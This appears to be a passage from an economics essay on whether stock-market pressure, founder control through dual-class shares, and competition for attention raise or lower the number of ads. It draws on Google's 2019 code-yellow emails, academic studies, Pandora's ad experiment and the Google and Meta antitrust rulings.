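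The market could also press Google through its chief financial officer. Page and Brin could refuse to give formal guidance, but analysts would still forecast Google's results, listening closely to what Porat told them, and investors would still have expectations. Once Porat had signaled better results, a bad quarter would disappoint the market and make her look unreliable. West's request in February came from a similar concern that investors could hold Google to a number it had written for its own staff.

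Internal targets then pass the pressure on to people who may never think about investors. A salesperson has to meet a quota, and finance tells the search team that its user goal must match that quota. Finance may have been gaining influence at the time. In October 2018 emails that Google (2023) had to hand over for the trial, Raghavan discussed the next day's budget questions with Carlos Kirjner of the finance department. According to one message, finance had not usually been involved in how Google's units divided up their resources, "something I would like to change".

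But private companies can have ambitious targets too, and Google's were much older than the code yellow. Raghavan testified that the search ads team consistently met a goal of roughly 20% revenue growth a year between 2010 and 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Closing Statement*. Eight years of growth at that rate would more than quadruple revenue. Over time, Google relied less on additional searches and more on increasing revenue from each one. By November 2018, someone at Google had written a document whose title called depending on the ads quality team for a further 20% increase in revenue per search a "fragile strategy". After years of meeting such a goal, managers might have treated a shortfall as an emergency even if the share price had stayed the same.

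Dischler may have mentioned the share price mainly because he thought it would persuade people. He needed help from teams that did not report to him and might not care much about ad revenue. He told them he did not want the message to be that they were doing this because the ads team needed money. The loss in value of employees' shares gave Chrome engineers a personal reason to help. His email is therefore strong evidence that he expected the share price to matter to his colleagues, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did.

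### What the government selected and how Google answered

The Justice Department was using these emails to prove that Google had monopoly power over advertisers, rather than to find out who was pressing Google's managers. In August 2024 the judge found that Google had charged more for text ads than a competitive market would allow, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. In its closing presentation the department put Dischler's email under the heading "Google Used Levers To Meet Wall Street Revenue Targets". Its lawyers cut the clauses about the sales quota and Porat's signal to investors, which makes the pressure seem to come entirely from Wall Street. They also quoted Dischler's answer about making the quarter but left out his previous answer, about improving quality.

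Google objected to this kind of selection in its *Defendant's Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), arguing that the plaintiffs took snippets out of context and often ignored what witnesses had said about them. By Google's count, the plaintiffs cited more than 450 exhibits that they had not used with any witness at trial. This objection is weak for Dischler's email, because he answered questions about it under oath and most of the thread is public.

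The emails may not be typical of Google, because the government chose which documents to present and managers have no reason to write emails like these when revenue is on plan. The redactions hide how far Google's revenue was below plan, so outsiders cannot tell whether Dischler was reacting to a small miss or a serious one. The emails show that the stock market could affect product discussions at Google even though its founders held the votes, but not how often it did.

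### Where Page and Brin were

Neither founder was among the people Dischler wrote to on May 3. Page was still chief executive of Alphabet and Brin its president, but Pichai ran Google. When Thakur wanted to appeal to someone higher up in February, he thought of Pichai, even though the founders had created the separation he was relying on. The exhibit list in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) includes an April 2019 email from Pichai with the subject "Ben G and Search", so he was at least discussing Gomes and the search team that spring. It also includes a 2017 email updating Brin on Apple, so Brin was not completely cut off from Google's business dealings. Either founder could have heard about the code yellow in conversation.

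Page and Brin had always intended to leave most decisions to others. In 2004 they wrote that Google's executives managed its daily operations, including finance and sales, and that even among the three leaders, one person often decided and told the others later. This limited the protection that the founders' votes could give. Page and Brin could use their votes to refuse a demand from shareholders, but in 2019 no shareholder had made one. The demand came from a manager who was trying to meet a plan, and Sabharwal and Gomes could not use those votes to refuse him.

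The founders could still have protected the search team by lowering the revenue plan, paying employees more in cash and less in shares, or telling Porat to give investors no hints about coming results. Perhaps they had delegated so much that they never saw a reason to do any of this. But they may also have been content with the plan. Page ran Google from 2011 to 2015, when the search ads team was meeting its goal of 20% growth a year, and he had plenty of time to choose a lower goal.

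## Are founder-controlled companies less driven by short-term results?

Page and Brin told investors that they would not run Google to meet quarterly targets, but in 2019 its managers were changing products to do so. Google may be unusual. Economists and legal scholars have studied hundreds of other dual-class companies, and they disagree about whether the stock market makes managers shortsighted and whether giving founders extra votes helps.

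### Why managers inflate earnings when investors are not fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed how concern for the share price can make managers shortsighted. Many economists had doubted this. They reasoned that if investors could tell a company was sacrificing its future for this year's profit, its share price would fall, so managers who cared about the price would avoid doing it. The argument fails in Stein's model because investors see the company's earnings but not whether managers have "borrowed" from next year's, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment.

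Suppose a manager owns 1% of a company that pays out all its earnings to shareholders. She will sell a tenth of her shares this year and keep the rest, and investors require a return of 10% a year. If she cuts customer support, this year's earnings will rise by $1 million, but next year's will fall by $1.3 million. The cut would hurt the company, because a loss of $1.3 million next year is equivalent to a loss of $1.18 million today, which is more than the $1 million gain.

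Investors cannot tell whether the extra $1 million came from the cut or from better business. From experience, they treat 20% of any earnings surprise as permanent. An extra $200,000 a year forever, discounted at 10%, is worth $2 million, so the company's market value rises by that amount. The manager receives $10,000 of the extra earnings and makes another $2,000 on the shares she sells. Next year she loses $11,700 on the shares she kept, a loss worth about $10,600 today. She comes out about $1,400 ahead, but would have lost about $1,800 if she had planned to keep all her shares.

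In general, the manager goes on borrowing until

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

Here b is the amount borrowed, c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs the company next year, r is the required return, π is the fraction of her shares that she sells at today's price, and α is the weight investors give to current earnings. With the numbers above (r = 0.1, π = 0.1, α = 0.2), the right-hand side is about 1.47, so she will turn down investments that return less than about 47%, although shareholders would want every investment that returns more than 10%. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1.10, and she will make every investment that shareholders would want.

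Investors in the model know all this. Suppose they expect the company to borrow $5 million each year at a cost of $6 million the year after. Its reported earnings are then $1 million a year lower than they would be without borrowing. Investors allow for this, so the share price is accurate. But if the manager stopped, the previous year's borrowing would still reduce reported earnings by $6 million in the first year, when investors expected a reduction of only $1 million. They would blame the other $5 million on worse business, and the share price would fall. Stein compares the manager's position to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if managers were honest and investors trusted them, but that trust would give managers a reason to cheat.

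The problem is worst for investments that outsiders cannot see. A new factory appears in the accounts, but low prices meant to win loyal customers appear only as lower profits. Showing fewer ads to retain users is a similar investment, so Stein's argument gives some reason to expect companies whose managers watch the share price to show too many ads.

Stein suggests several reasons why managers might care about the current share price, including the threat of a takeover, a need to issue new shares, and pay that depends on the share price. A founder with a majority of the votes can block a takeover, but voting control doesn't remove the other two reasons. Both now apply to Alphabet, which uses share-based pay and recently sold stock.

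The pressure also depends on what investors want. When a company's future rests on a product it has not yet developed, investors learn little from its current earnings. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Aghion and Stein (2008) add that investors can shift their emphasis between growth and profit margins. If a young platform's investors care most about its number of users, their pressure could lead it to show fewer ads.

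### What founder control protects, and for how long

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, the legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani (2016) defend the rights of controlling shareholders. They argue that entrepreneurs want control so that they can pursue their vision in their own way and make the company more valuable, rather than to take a larger share of its value. A vision, in their sense, is any strategy that the entrepreneur believes will earn more than the market return. If it succeeds, every investor gains in proportion to their shares.

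The argument for founder control is most persuasive when the founder knows something that investors cannot yet judge. But founders can also believe in a bad strategy, and their votes protect that too. The argument also applies whether the founder's vision is a service with few ads or a much larger advertising business.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) accepts that founder control may be valuable at first, but argues that the case for it weakens with time. The founder's special insight matters less as the company matures. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping most of their votes, so they bear less of the losses from their mistakes. If a company wastes $1 billion, a founder with 40% of the shares loses $400 million, while one with 5% loses $50 million.

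The founder with 5% also has little reason to give up control. If giving it up would raise the company's value by $10 billion, she would gain only $500 million, and she may value being in charge more than that. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders independent of the controller vote to extend them.

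### What happens as dual-class companies age

Most studies evaluate companies using Tobin's q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A high q means investors expect the company to create more value from its assets than they cost.

*Incentives vs. Control* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2004) compared American dual-class companies with one another from 1994 to 2001, separating insiders' claim on profits from their share of the votes. Company value rose with insiders' claim on profits until that reached about 33%, and fell as their share of the votes rose, until that reached about 45%. Sales growth, capital spending, and combined spending on research and advertising followed the same pattern. If greater voting control caused the declines, it led managers to invest too little, which is the opposite of what a founder's long-term vision should do. But many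 of these companies were family firms or media businesses, and few resembled Google.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) followed 695 companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. It matched 563 of them with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profitability and went public within two years of them. At the end of the year of listing, the average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of 14%. From about the seventh year, q was about 0.2 lower for the dual-class companies, after adjusting for other differences. In two of the three checks on this result, the discount appeared only after nine years or more.

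The early premium came from companies with young founders. Over the first six years, dual-class companies with a founder aged 49 or younger in a top position had a q about 0.57 higher than single-class companies without a founder in charge. Older founders brought no clear premium, and neither did founders of single-class companies. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's argument. Page, Brin and Zuckerberg were all far younger than 49 when their companies listed.

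*Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) reached a similar result with 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. In their first twelve years after listing, these companies were worth 9% more than comparable single-class ones. As they matured, their q fell 10% more than that of single-class companies. Their profit margins, productivity and innovation also declined by comparison.

Investors seemed to expect dual-class shares to help young companies and hurt mature ones. When young companies announced a switch to dual-class shares, their share prices rose 3.5% more than the market would explain, while those of mature companies fell 1.2%. Mature companies that announced a return to a single class gained 4.4%. Yet of the 373 dual-class companies that had listed since 1994, only 56 had made that change.

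By 2019 Google had been public for fifteen years, which is past the turning point in both studies. Its managers' worries about quarterly results therefore do not contradict the idea that founder control helps young companies.

### Direct evidence on short-term pressure

Investment is a more direct sign than a company's value of whether its managers are thinking ahead. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared investment by listed American companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 yearly observations of private companies from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to changes in their opportunities.

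Private companies differ from listed ones in many ways, but a further test points to the share price as the cause of their different responses to opportunities. Listed companies whose share prices did not react to earnings news responded to opportunities as strongly as private ones did, and the gap widened the more prices reacted. Stein's model predicts this, because α is larger when earnings news moves the price. Founders' votes may weaken this pressure indirectly. Cremers and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Jordan, Kim and Liu, which found that dual-class companies have fewer short-term institutional investors.

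Kim and Michaely found that as dual-class companies mature, their investment also becomes less responsive to opportunities. They blame too little shareholder pressure on managers, while Asker and colleagues blame too much pressure. A weak response to opportunities therefore doesn't by itself show that a company is shortsighted.

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews the newest research on companies whose shares carry unequal votes and finds the evidence on company value inconclusive. The share of American companies listing with this dual-class structure rose from about 10% in 2000 to 35% in 2025. The paper's own data on 3,290 listings show no sign that chief executives keep their jobs longer at dual-class companies. Founders who were chief executive at the listing and later stepped down did so after an average of 5.2 years at dual-class companies and 5.4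 years at others.

A 2025 study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, which Adams and Ferreira describe, helps explain this. It compares each of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies with two single-class companies. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the others, so the extra votes do seem to protect companies from takeovers. But the annual chance that a chief executive would leave for reasons other than a takeover was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at the others. Poor performance explained a similar share of departures in both groups, so managers at dual-class companies still have reason to worry about results.

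These averages are a poor guide to Zuckerberg, because nobody can outvote him. Field and Lowry studied dual-class listings from 1988 to 2017, and in nearly 60% of them the chief executive held less than 10% of the votes. Pichai, whom Google's founders could replace, is closer to the typical case.

According to Adams and Ferreira, Dayani (2026) found that dual-class companies volunteer more profit forecasts than other companies, especially when the news is bad. Google's refusal to give such forecasts was therefore its founders' own decision rather than typical of dual-class companies.

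### Founders who get control are different

Companies do not adopt dual-class shares at random. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2022 study of nearly 6,000 listings from 1994 to 2019, in which Aggarwal and colleagues found that founder-controlled dual-class companies rose from 3% of listings before 2007 to 19% in 2017–2019. These companies were more common in industries where private capital was plentiful. A founder who can easily raise money elsewhere can insist on keeping control. If investors are competing to buy into a company, it may get both a high price and a dual-class structure, even if the structure adds nothing to its value. Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results also fit this explanation.

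The choice of comparison companies can reverse the result. Before Cremers and colleagues matched companies by industry, size and profitability, dual-class companies had a lower average q than single-class ones, even in the year of listing.

The final version of *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) tried to deal with the problem by using characteristics that predict dual-class shares but should not otherwise affect a company's value. The estimates stayed similar but became less certain. One of the best predictors was whether the company was named after a person, but Adams and Ferreira object that such a name often means a founder or family is still involved, which can affect value directly. Kim and Michaely compared the same companies over time, and also matched companies that had the same q when they listed. They still found a steeper decline at dual-class companies. High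 starting prices are therefore unlikely to explain everything, but founders who expect to disagree with shareholders later may be the ones who insist on control.

Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) studied the nearest thing to an experiment, a change in 1930s Belgium that companies did not choose. The Brussels exchange began marking dual-class companies with asterisks, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Adams and Ferreira report that companies that had adopted it later in their lives lost value when the asterisks appeared and gained value when parliament abolished it. The share prices of companies that had been dual-class from the start did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly with the abolition. This supports the idea that the structure suits young companies better. But the law affected all the companies at once, so their share prices probably moved together, and the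 results may look more certain than they are.

### Would a patient owner sell fewer ads?

Mark Roe of Harvard Law School thinks people blame too much on the stock market's short horizon. *Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (Oxford Business Law Blog, 2022) reviews his book on the subject. He notes that American research spending has risen and that companies' cash reserves have grown despite large share buybacks. Studies of individual companies are split about evenly, and he finds the ones that see no problem more convincing. But national totals don't show how any one company behaves. Google could invest heavily in research and still rush out changes to its ads before the end of a quarter.

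Roe's other objection matters more for advertising. He argues in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that companies usually pollute or mistreat workers because the harm falls on other people, not because managers are short-sighted. A company can leak toxins year after year as a long-term strategy. Similarly, if advertising harms users' privacy but they keep using the service, a patient owner has no financial reason to stop.

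Patience limits advertising only when the harm later reduces the company's own profits. Suppose showing more ads would earn a platform an extra $100 million this year but drive some users away for good. If losing them costs $15 million a year forever, the loss has a present value of $150 million at a 10% discount rate, and a patient owner will not show the extra ads. If it costs $5 million a year, the present value is only $50 million, and even a patient owner will show them.

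A patient owner may also want advertising that a shortsighted one would not pay for. A better targeting system might cost $100 million a year for three years and then bring in $100 million a year. A manager worried about this year's earnings might cancel it, while a founder with a long horizon would build it.

None of these studies measures ad load or advertising revenue per user, and the measures they do use can't substitute for either. A company's q rises when investors hope its advertising business will grow, and a better way of targeting ads can count as innovation. Even if founder control makes companies more patient, it could either increase or reduce advertising.

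## Does competition for attention lead to more advertising or less?

Competition from rivals could also increase or reduce advertising, and economic models support both possibilities. Two American antitrust cases, one against Google and one against Meta, have made public some of what the companies know about how users and advertisers respond.

### Ads as a price

People pay for a free service partly by putting up with its ads. If more ads are like a higher price, competition should reduce them. Simon Anderson and Stephen Coate developed this idea in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, published in 2005. Each viewer in their model watches only one channel, so a channel that runs more commercials loses viewers to its rival. A company that owns both channels has less to fear, because some of the viewers it drives away from one will turn to the other. It therefore runs more commercials than two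 competing owners would. (Anderson and Coate did not think that fewer ads were always better. Ads help businesses find customers, so competing channels may run too few of them for society's good.)

A small model shows how much difference a rival can make. Suppose a person would spend T hours a month on a platform without ads, and that this time falls as e^(−βa) when the platform shows a ads an hour. Here β measures how readily people leave. If it is 0.05, each extra ad an hour reduces their time by about 5%. If advertisers pay a fixed price p for each ad, then

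monthly revenue per user = p × a × T × e^(−βa)

Raising the ad load, a, sells more ads per hour but reduces the hours people spend on the platform. The slope of revenue with respect to a is pTe^(−βa)(1 − βa), which is positive when a is below 1/β and negative when it is above. Revenue is therefore highest at a = 1/β, or 20 ads an hour when β is 0.05. If a new rival makes people twice as ready to leave in response to ads, β rises to 0.10 and the revenue-maximizing ad load falls to 10 ads an hour.

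Suppose T is 10 hours. Before the rival arrives, the person spends 3.7 hours a month on the platform and sees 74 ads. If the platform keeps showing 20 ads an hour after the rival arrives, the person spends only 1.4 hours and sees 27 ads. If it cuts the ad load to 10 an hour, the person spends 3.7 hours again and sees 37 ads. The cut leaves the platform with half its original revenue per user, which is still more than it would earn by showing 20 ads an hour.

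In this model, the most profitable ad load is 1/β, however much money the platform needs. If a rival forces it to spend more on features, showing more ads will help pay for them only if its ad load was below 1/β. Beyond that point, more ads reduce revenue. So the argument that rivals force platforms to sell more ads assumes that the platforms had been showing fewer than the most profitable number, perhaps because their founders disliked ads or wanted to attract users first.

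### When rivals lead to more ads

In Anderson and Coate's model, each viewer chooses one channel, but most people online use several platforms. This is called multi-homing, and it lets an advertiser reach the same person in more than one place. Attila Ambrus, Emilio Calvano and Markus Reisinger studied its effects in *Either or Both Competition* (2016). A person whom advertisers can also reach elsewhere is worth less to a platform, so the platform has less to lose by driving that person away with ads.

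Suppose a platform shows 20 ads to each of 100 users and earns 1 cent per ad, or $20 in total. If it adds one more ad per user, six users leave and revenue falls to $19.74, so it stays at 20. Then a rival arrives, and 40 users start using both platforms. Advertisers can also reach these 40 on the rival, so they now pay the first platform only 0.2 cents for each ad shown to them, and its revenue drops to $13.60. If the platform now adds one more ad per user, and the six users who leave all use the rival too, revenue rises to $14.03, so the rival's arrival has given the platform a reason to show more ads.

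The price of ads can have a similar effect. The first model held it fixed, but it usually falls as platforms sell more ads. Suppose the price of reaching someone is 3 cents minus 0.1 cents for every ad that person sees in a day. A single platform with all of the person's attention earns most by showing 15 ads at 1.5 cents each. Selling more would lower the price of every ad. If two platforms share the person's attention, each ignores how its extra ads lower the other's prices. Each shows 10 ads, so the person sees 20, and the price falls to 1 cent.

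*Attention Oligopoly* (Prat and Valletti, 2022) gives another reason why a dominant platform might restrict ads. In the paper's model, platforms know what each user might want to buy, and they sell ads to both established companies and newcomers. An established shoe company, for example, will pay extra to keep a newcomer's ads away from its customers. A platform with most of a person's attention can sell it that protection by showing few ads at a high price. If several platforms share the person's attention, the shoe company would have to buy up space on all of them, so the newcomer's ads are more likely to reach that person. Competition then leads to more ads at lower prices.

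In both numerical examples, the rival increases the number of ads but reduces revenue per user, from 22.5 cents a day to 20 in the last one. So multi-homing and falling ad prices could explain why people see more ads, but they cannot by themselves explain why Google and Facebook earned so much more from each person.

Competition could raise revenue per user if platforms compete by improving something other than the number of ads. A platform with better videos has a larger T, so it can sell more ads without showing more each hour. Better targeting can raise p. It can also lower β, since people may mind relevant ads less, and a lower β raises the best ad load. A company could make these improvements without rivals, but rivals make them more urgent.

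### How quickly people leave

The most thorough public test of β comes from the music service Pandora. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes an experiment that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups, which heard different numbers of ads for 21 months. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Some groups had more frequent breaks and others had more ads in each break, but listeners responded almost entirely to the total number of ads per hour.

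In Pandora's experiment, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%. It also led more people, especially older listeners, to buy an ad-free subscription. Pandora therefore kept some of the listeners who disliked the ads and earned subscription revenue from them. The experiment does not show whether the others moved to a rival or just listened to less music.

These effects are real but small. If Pandora had gone from four ads an hour to five, listening would have fallen by about 2%, but listeners would still have heard about 22% more ads in total. At a fixed price per ad, that would have been very profitable, so annoyance alone probably didn't keep Pandora from running more ads. Pandora may have had trouble finding enough advertisers willing to pay the same price for the extra space.

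The effect on listening after 21 months was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found, because people don't leave a service as soon as it adds commercials. A company that relied on one-month tests would underestimate β by two thirds and choose an ad load three times as high as the best one. Google's own long experiments showed a different delayed harm, as users slowly learned to ignore its ads. Because listeners respond slowly, extra ads can raise revenue this quarter and reduce it later, which gives managers an easy way to borrow from future earnings, as Stein described.

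### Google's prices for search ads

The code yellow emails became public in United States v. Google, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled about 90% of American searches. It had paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine, which made it hard for rivals to reach users. Mehta also found that Google had raised the prices of text ads, the ads that look like search results, without considering what its rivals charged, which he thought only a company with monopoly power could do.

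Google sells these ads by auction, so it does not set prices directly, but it can raise them by changing the auction's rules. One method, called squashing, treats the runner-up's ad as more likely to attract clicks than Google really expects. In the earlier example, one advertiser bids $0.75 per click with a 4% chance of a click, and another bids $2.00 with a 1% chance. The first wins and needs to pay only $0.50 per click to stay ahead. If Google treats the second advertiser's chance as 1.2%, the winner must pay $0.60, even though the bids and ads have not changed.

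Mehta found that Google raised ad prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations. Google argued that its ads had improved, but he did not accept this as a full explanation of the higher prices. He also cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that making its search results significantly worse would not reduce its search revenue. This matters for ad load as well as ad prices, because a company that can worsen its results without losing revenue has little to fear from users who dislike its ads.

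In its closing slides, the government emphasized Wall Street's targets, but Mehta did not have to decide why Google wanted the money to find that rivals were not stopping it from charging more. He also accepted that there was a wider market for all search advertising, including ads on shopping sites such as Amazon, but rejected the government's claim that Google had monopoly power over it. The ruling therefore supports the claim that weak competition let Google raise the price of text ads, but not that Google faced no competition for advertisers.

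Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported that the government followed in February because Mehta had put only modest limits on Google's contracts and had not made it sell Chrome. The government wants the appeals court to consider a ban on paying to be the default search engine, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Google LLC*. The court had not scheduled oral argument by October 21, 2026, the date of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

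### How many ads Facebook's users will tolerate

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued Meta in 2020. It argued that Meta had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Since Facebook and Instagram are free, the FTC had to show that Meta had harmed users in ways other than raising prices, and one of its main examples was increased ad load.

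The ad load on Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Users did not like this. Facebook withholds all ads from a small group of people, and they spend 7% more time on it than others do. Zuckerberg described ad load to Meta's board as a "tax". But the difference is small, and the FTC (2025) argued that Meta could triple the number of ads without a material fall in use because people had no alternative.

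In January 2025, ads made up 19.7% of what Americans saw in Facebook's feed. If removing them all increases time spent by 7%, then in the simple model β is about 0.0034 for each percentage point of ad load, and the best ad load is nearly 300%, which is impossible. Even if β were three times as large, because ads have a larger effect in long tests than in short ones, as they did at Pandora, the best ad load would still be about 97%.

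So at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong for Facebook. People might tolerate a feed with 20% ads but leave quickly at 60%, so β rises with the ad load. The price of each ad would probably also fall if Facebook sold several times as many. The experiment may also miss some of the harm. If ads make one person post less, that person's friends have less to read, including those in the group without ads. A December 2018 Meta presentation, quoted in slides prepared for the *FTC v. Meta* trial (Hemphill, 2025), warned that randomized tests underestimate the effect of ad load for this reason.

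Scott Hemphill, a professor who testified for the FTC, had urged the agency to investigate Meta before it hired him, and Boasberg doubted that he had approached the evidence with an open mind. But his figures on ad load come from Meta's own data. The table shows how much the feed's ad load varied with age in the United States in January 2025.

| Age | Ads as a share of items in Facebook's feed | Roughly one ad in every |
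|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 4.3% | 23 items |
| 18–24 | 8.2% | 12 items |
| 25–34 | 16.3% | 6 items |
| 35 and over | 21–22% in every age group | 5 items |
| All users | 19.7% | 5 items |

Meta sets each person's ad load partly by how much it expects ads to reduce that person's use, showing fewer ads to people who are more sensitive to them. A 2020 document that Hemphill quotes calls this "Smart Ad Load Techniques". In April 2021, Facebook's advertising team told Zuckerberg that ads were reducing teenagers' visits by 6.1% and young adults' by 3.7% in North America and Western Europe. The team estimated that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would win back about half of their lost visits.

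If competition for users limits advertising, people with good alternatives should see fewer ads. Young people were the keenest users of TikTok, so they had a good alternative to Meta's apps, and by 2025 Meta showed them far fewer ads than it showed older people. Advertisers may pay less to reach teenagers, which could explain part of the difference. But if competition mainly forced Meta to sell more ads, it would be strange for Meta to show fewer to the users it was most likely to lose.

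### Instagram's ads after the takeover

Before Facebook (now Meta) bought Instagram, investors in Instagram did not press its co-founder Kevin Systrom to sell ads. They thought advertising was an obvious way to make money later and wanted him to concentrate on growth, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025). After the takeover, Instagram introduced ads cautiously, with Zuckerberg's support. In 2015, the FTC says, Meta forced it to increase them sharply because Meta was "under the gun" with "revenue pressure". These findings are the FTC's proposals to the court, not the court's rulings, and the claim about 2015 relies on testimony from Systrom, who had fallen out with Meta's management. If he was right, the immediate reason for the increase was a revenue target rather than a rival.

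John Hegeman, Meta's chief revenue officer, testified that he and others had more than once raised the average ad load on Facebook and Instagram to meet revenue targets, according to the legal news service MLex. This resembles Google's code yellow. It also fits the Pandora result, because Meta could collect the extra revenue before most of the annoyed users had cut back.

By the second quarter of 2022, ads made up 17.8% of Instagram's feed in North America and 19.5% of its Stories, the posts that disappear after a day. In a 2019 survey of 230,000 Instagram users, the two most common complaints were already about too many ads, MLex reported.

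Owning both Facebook and Instagram may have given Meta another reason to put more ads on Instagram. According to MLex, internal documents described an effort to increase Instagram's advertising to get people to use Facebook more. An independent Instagram would have had no reason to help Facebook. Anderson and Coate's model also predicts more ads under common ownership, because an owner of two channels loses less when viewers move from one to the other. The documents are some of the clearest evidence that less competition led to more ads, though they do not show how large the increase was.

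### What TikTok changed

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and drew users' time away from Meta. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok. A document for Meta's board predicted that TikTok's growth would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

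Experiments and bans gave more evidence that people treat these apps as alternatives. The economist John List, who testified for Meta, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Their time on the two apps fell by about two thirds, and more of that time went to YouTube than to any other app outside Meta. When India banned TikTok in 2020, List compared time spent on Facebook there with a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while time spent in the comparison group had not changed.

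None of this evidence measures what people would do if Facebook showed slightly more ads. India banned other apps at the same time, and an outage or a payment of $4 an hour is a much bigger change than a few extra ads. Hemphill also cited Meta's analysis of a 2017 Facebook outage, which found that about two thirds of the time people would have spent on Facebook did not go to other apps on their phones. Still, List's experiment helps interpret the 7% figure. If people will give up most of their time on Facebook for $4 an hour, they must have other things to do. It is therefore more likely that they stay because the ads do not bother them much than because they have no alternative.

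Meta responded to TikTok with Reels, a short-video feature it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. In an experiment, Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those without it. But Meta showed fewer ads on Reels than elsewhere, and TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta also spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024.

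Competition from TikTok therefore reduced advertising at first, but it also gave Meta the chance to sell more ads later. Suppose someone switches from the old feed to Reels, spends 50% more time there, and sees half as many ads per hour. They see 25% fewer ads in total than before. If Meta then raises the ad load on Reels to the old feed's level and they keep spending as much time there, they see 50% more ads than they did on the old feed. Meta had begun to raise the ad load on Reels by the time of the trial in 2025.

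Boasberg and the FTC disagreed about why Reels had fewer ads. The FTC thought that Meta had to limit ads on Reels because short videos competed with TikTok, while posts from friends had no close substitute. Boasberg accepted Hegeman's explanation that Meta starts most new features with few ads and adds more once people are used to them. Meta had done this with its mobile feed and Stories. A new tab that showed only friends' posts had no ads at all, which is hard to explain if Meta shows more ads wherever friends' posts matter most. But the two explanations are compatible, because Meta has a good reason to start with few ads if people who dislike a new feature can easily go elsewhere.

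### The Meta ruling and its limits

On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled that Meta was not a monopoly. The FTC had defined a market of apps for keeping up with friends and family, which included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small service called MeWe. Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube belonged in that market too. By then, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30% of the time spent in the market, too little for a monopoly.

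He also rejected the argument about ad load. He reasoned that if Meta could have made more money years earlier by showing as many ads as it does today, it would have done so. He concluded that its users must have become more willing to accept ads, probably because the ads had improved. Under a rule in a Meta document, the company would increase ad load only when ad quality was rising. People had also become more likely to buy something after seeing an ad.

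The evidence about better ads is strong, but the reasoning depends on the assumption that Meta was always showing the most profitable number of ads. By Boasberg's own account, Meta deliberately showed fewer ads than would have maximized short-term profit while a new feature was growing, then raised the number once it "had won a foothold". Some of the increase may therefore have been a delayed return on attracting users who later found it harder to leave. Hegeman's testimony that Meta raised ad load to meet revenue targets is another reason to doubt that ad quality was the only consideration.

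Boasberg decided only whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025, because he held that the FTC had to prove a current violation. He said apps for keeping up with friends may have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. His ruling therefore does not settle whether weak competition allowed Facebook to raise its ad load before TikTok became a serious rival.

The FTC announced an appeal on January 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In May it argued that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, not when the case went to trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general supported the agency in June, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. If the appeals court agrees about the timing, the years before TikTok's rise will matter much more.

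### Which increases competition can explain

Competition is a good explanation of why Meta worked so hard to increase the time people spend on its apps. Meta built Reels because TikTok was taking its users, and people who had Reels stayed longer. More time means more ads per user even at the same ad load, so the rivalry led to more advertising.

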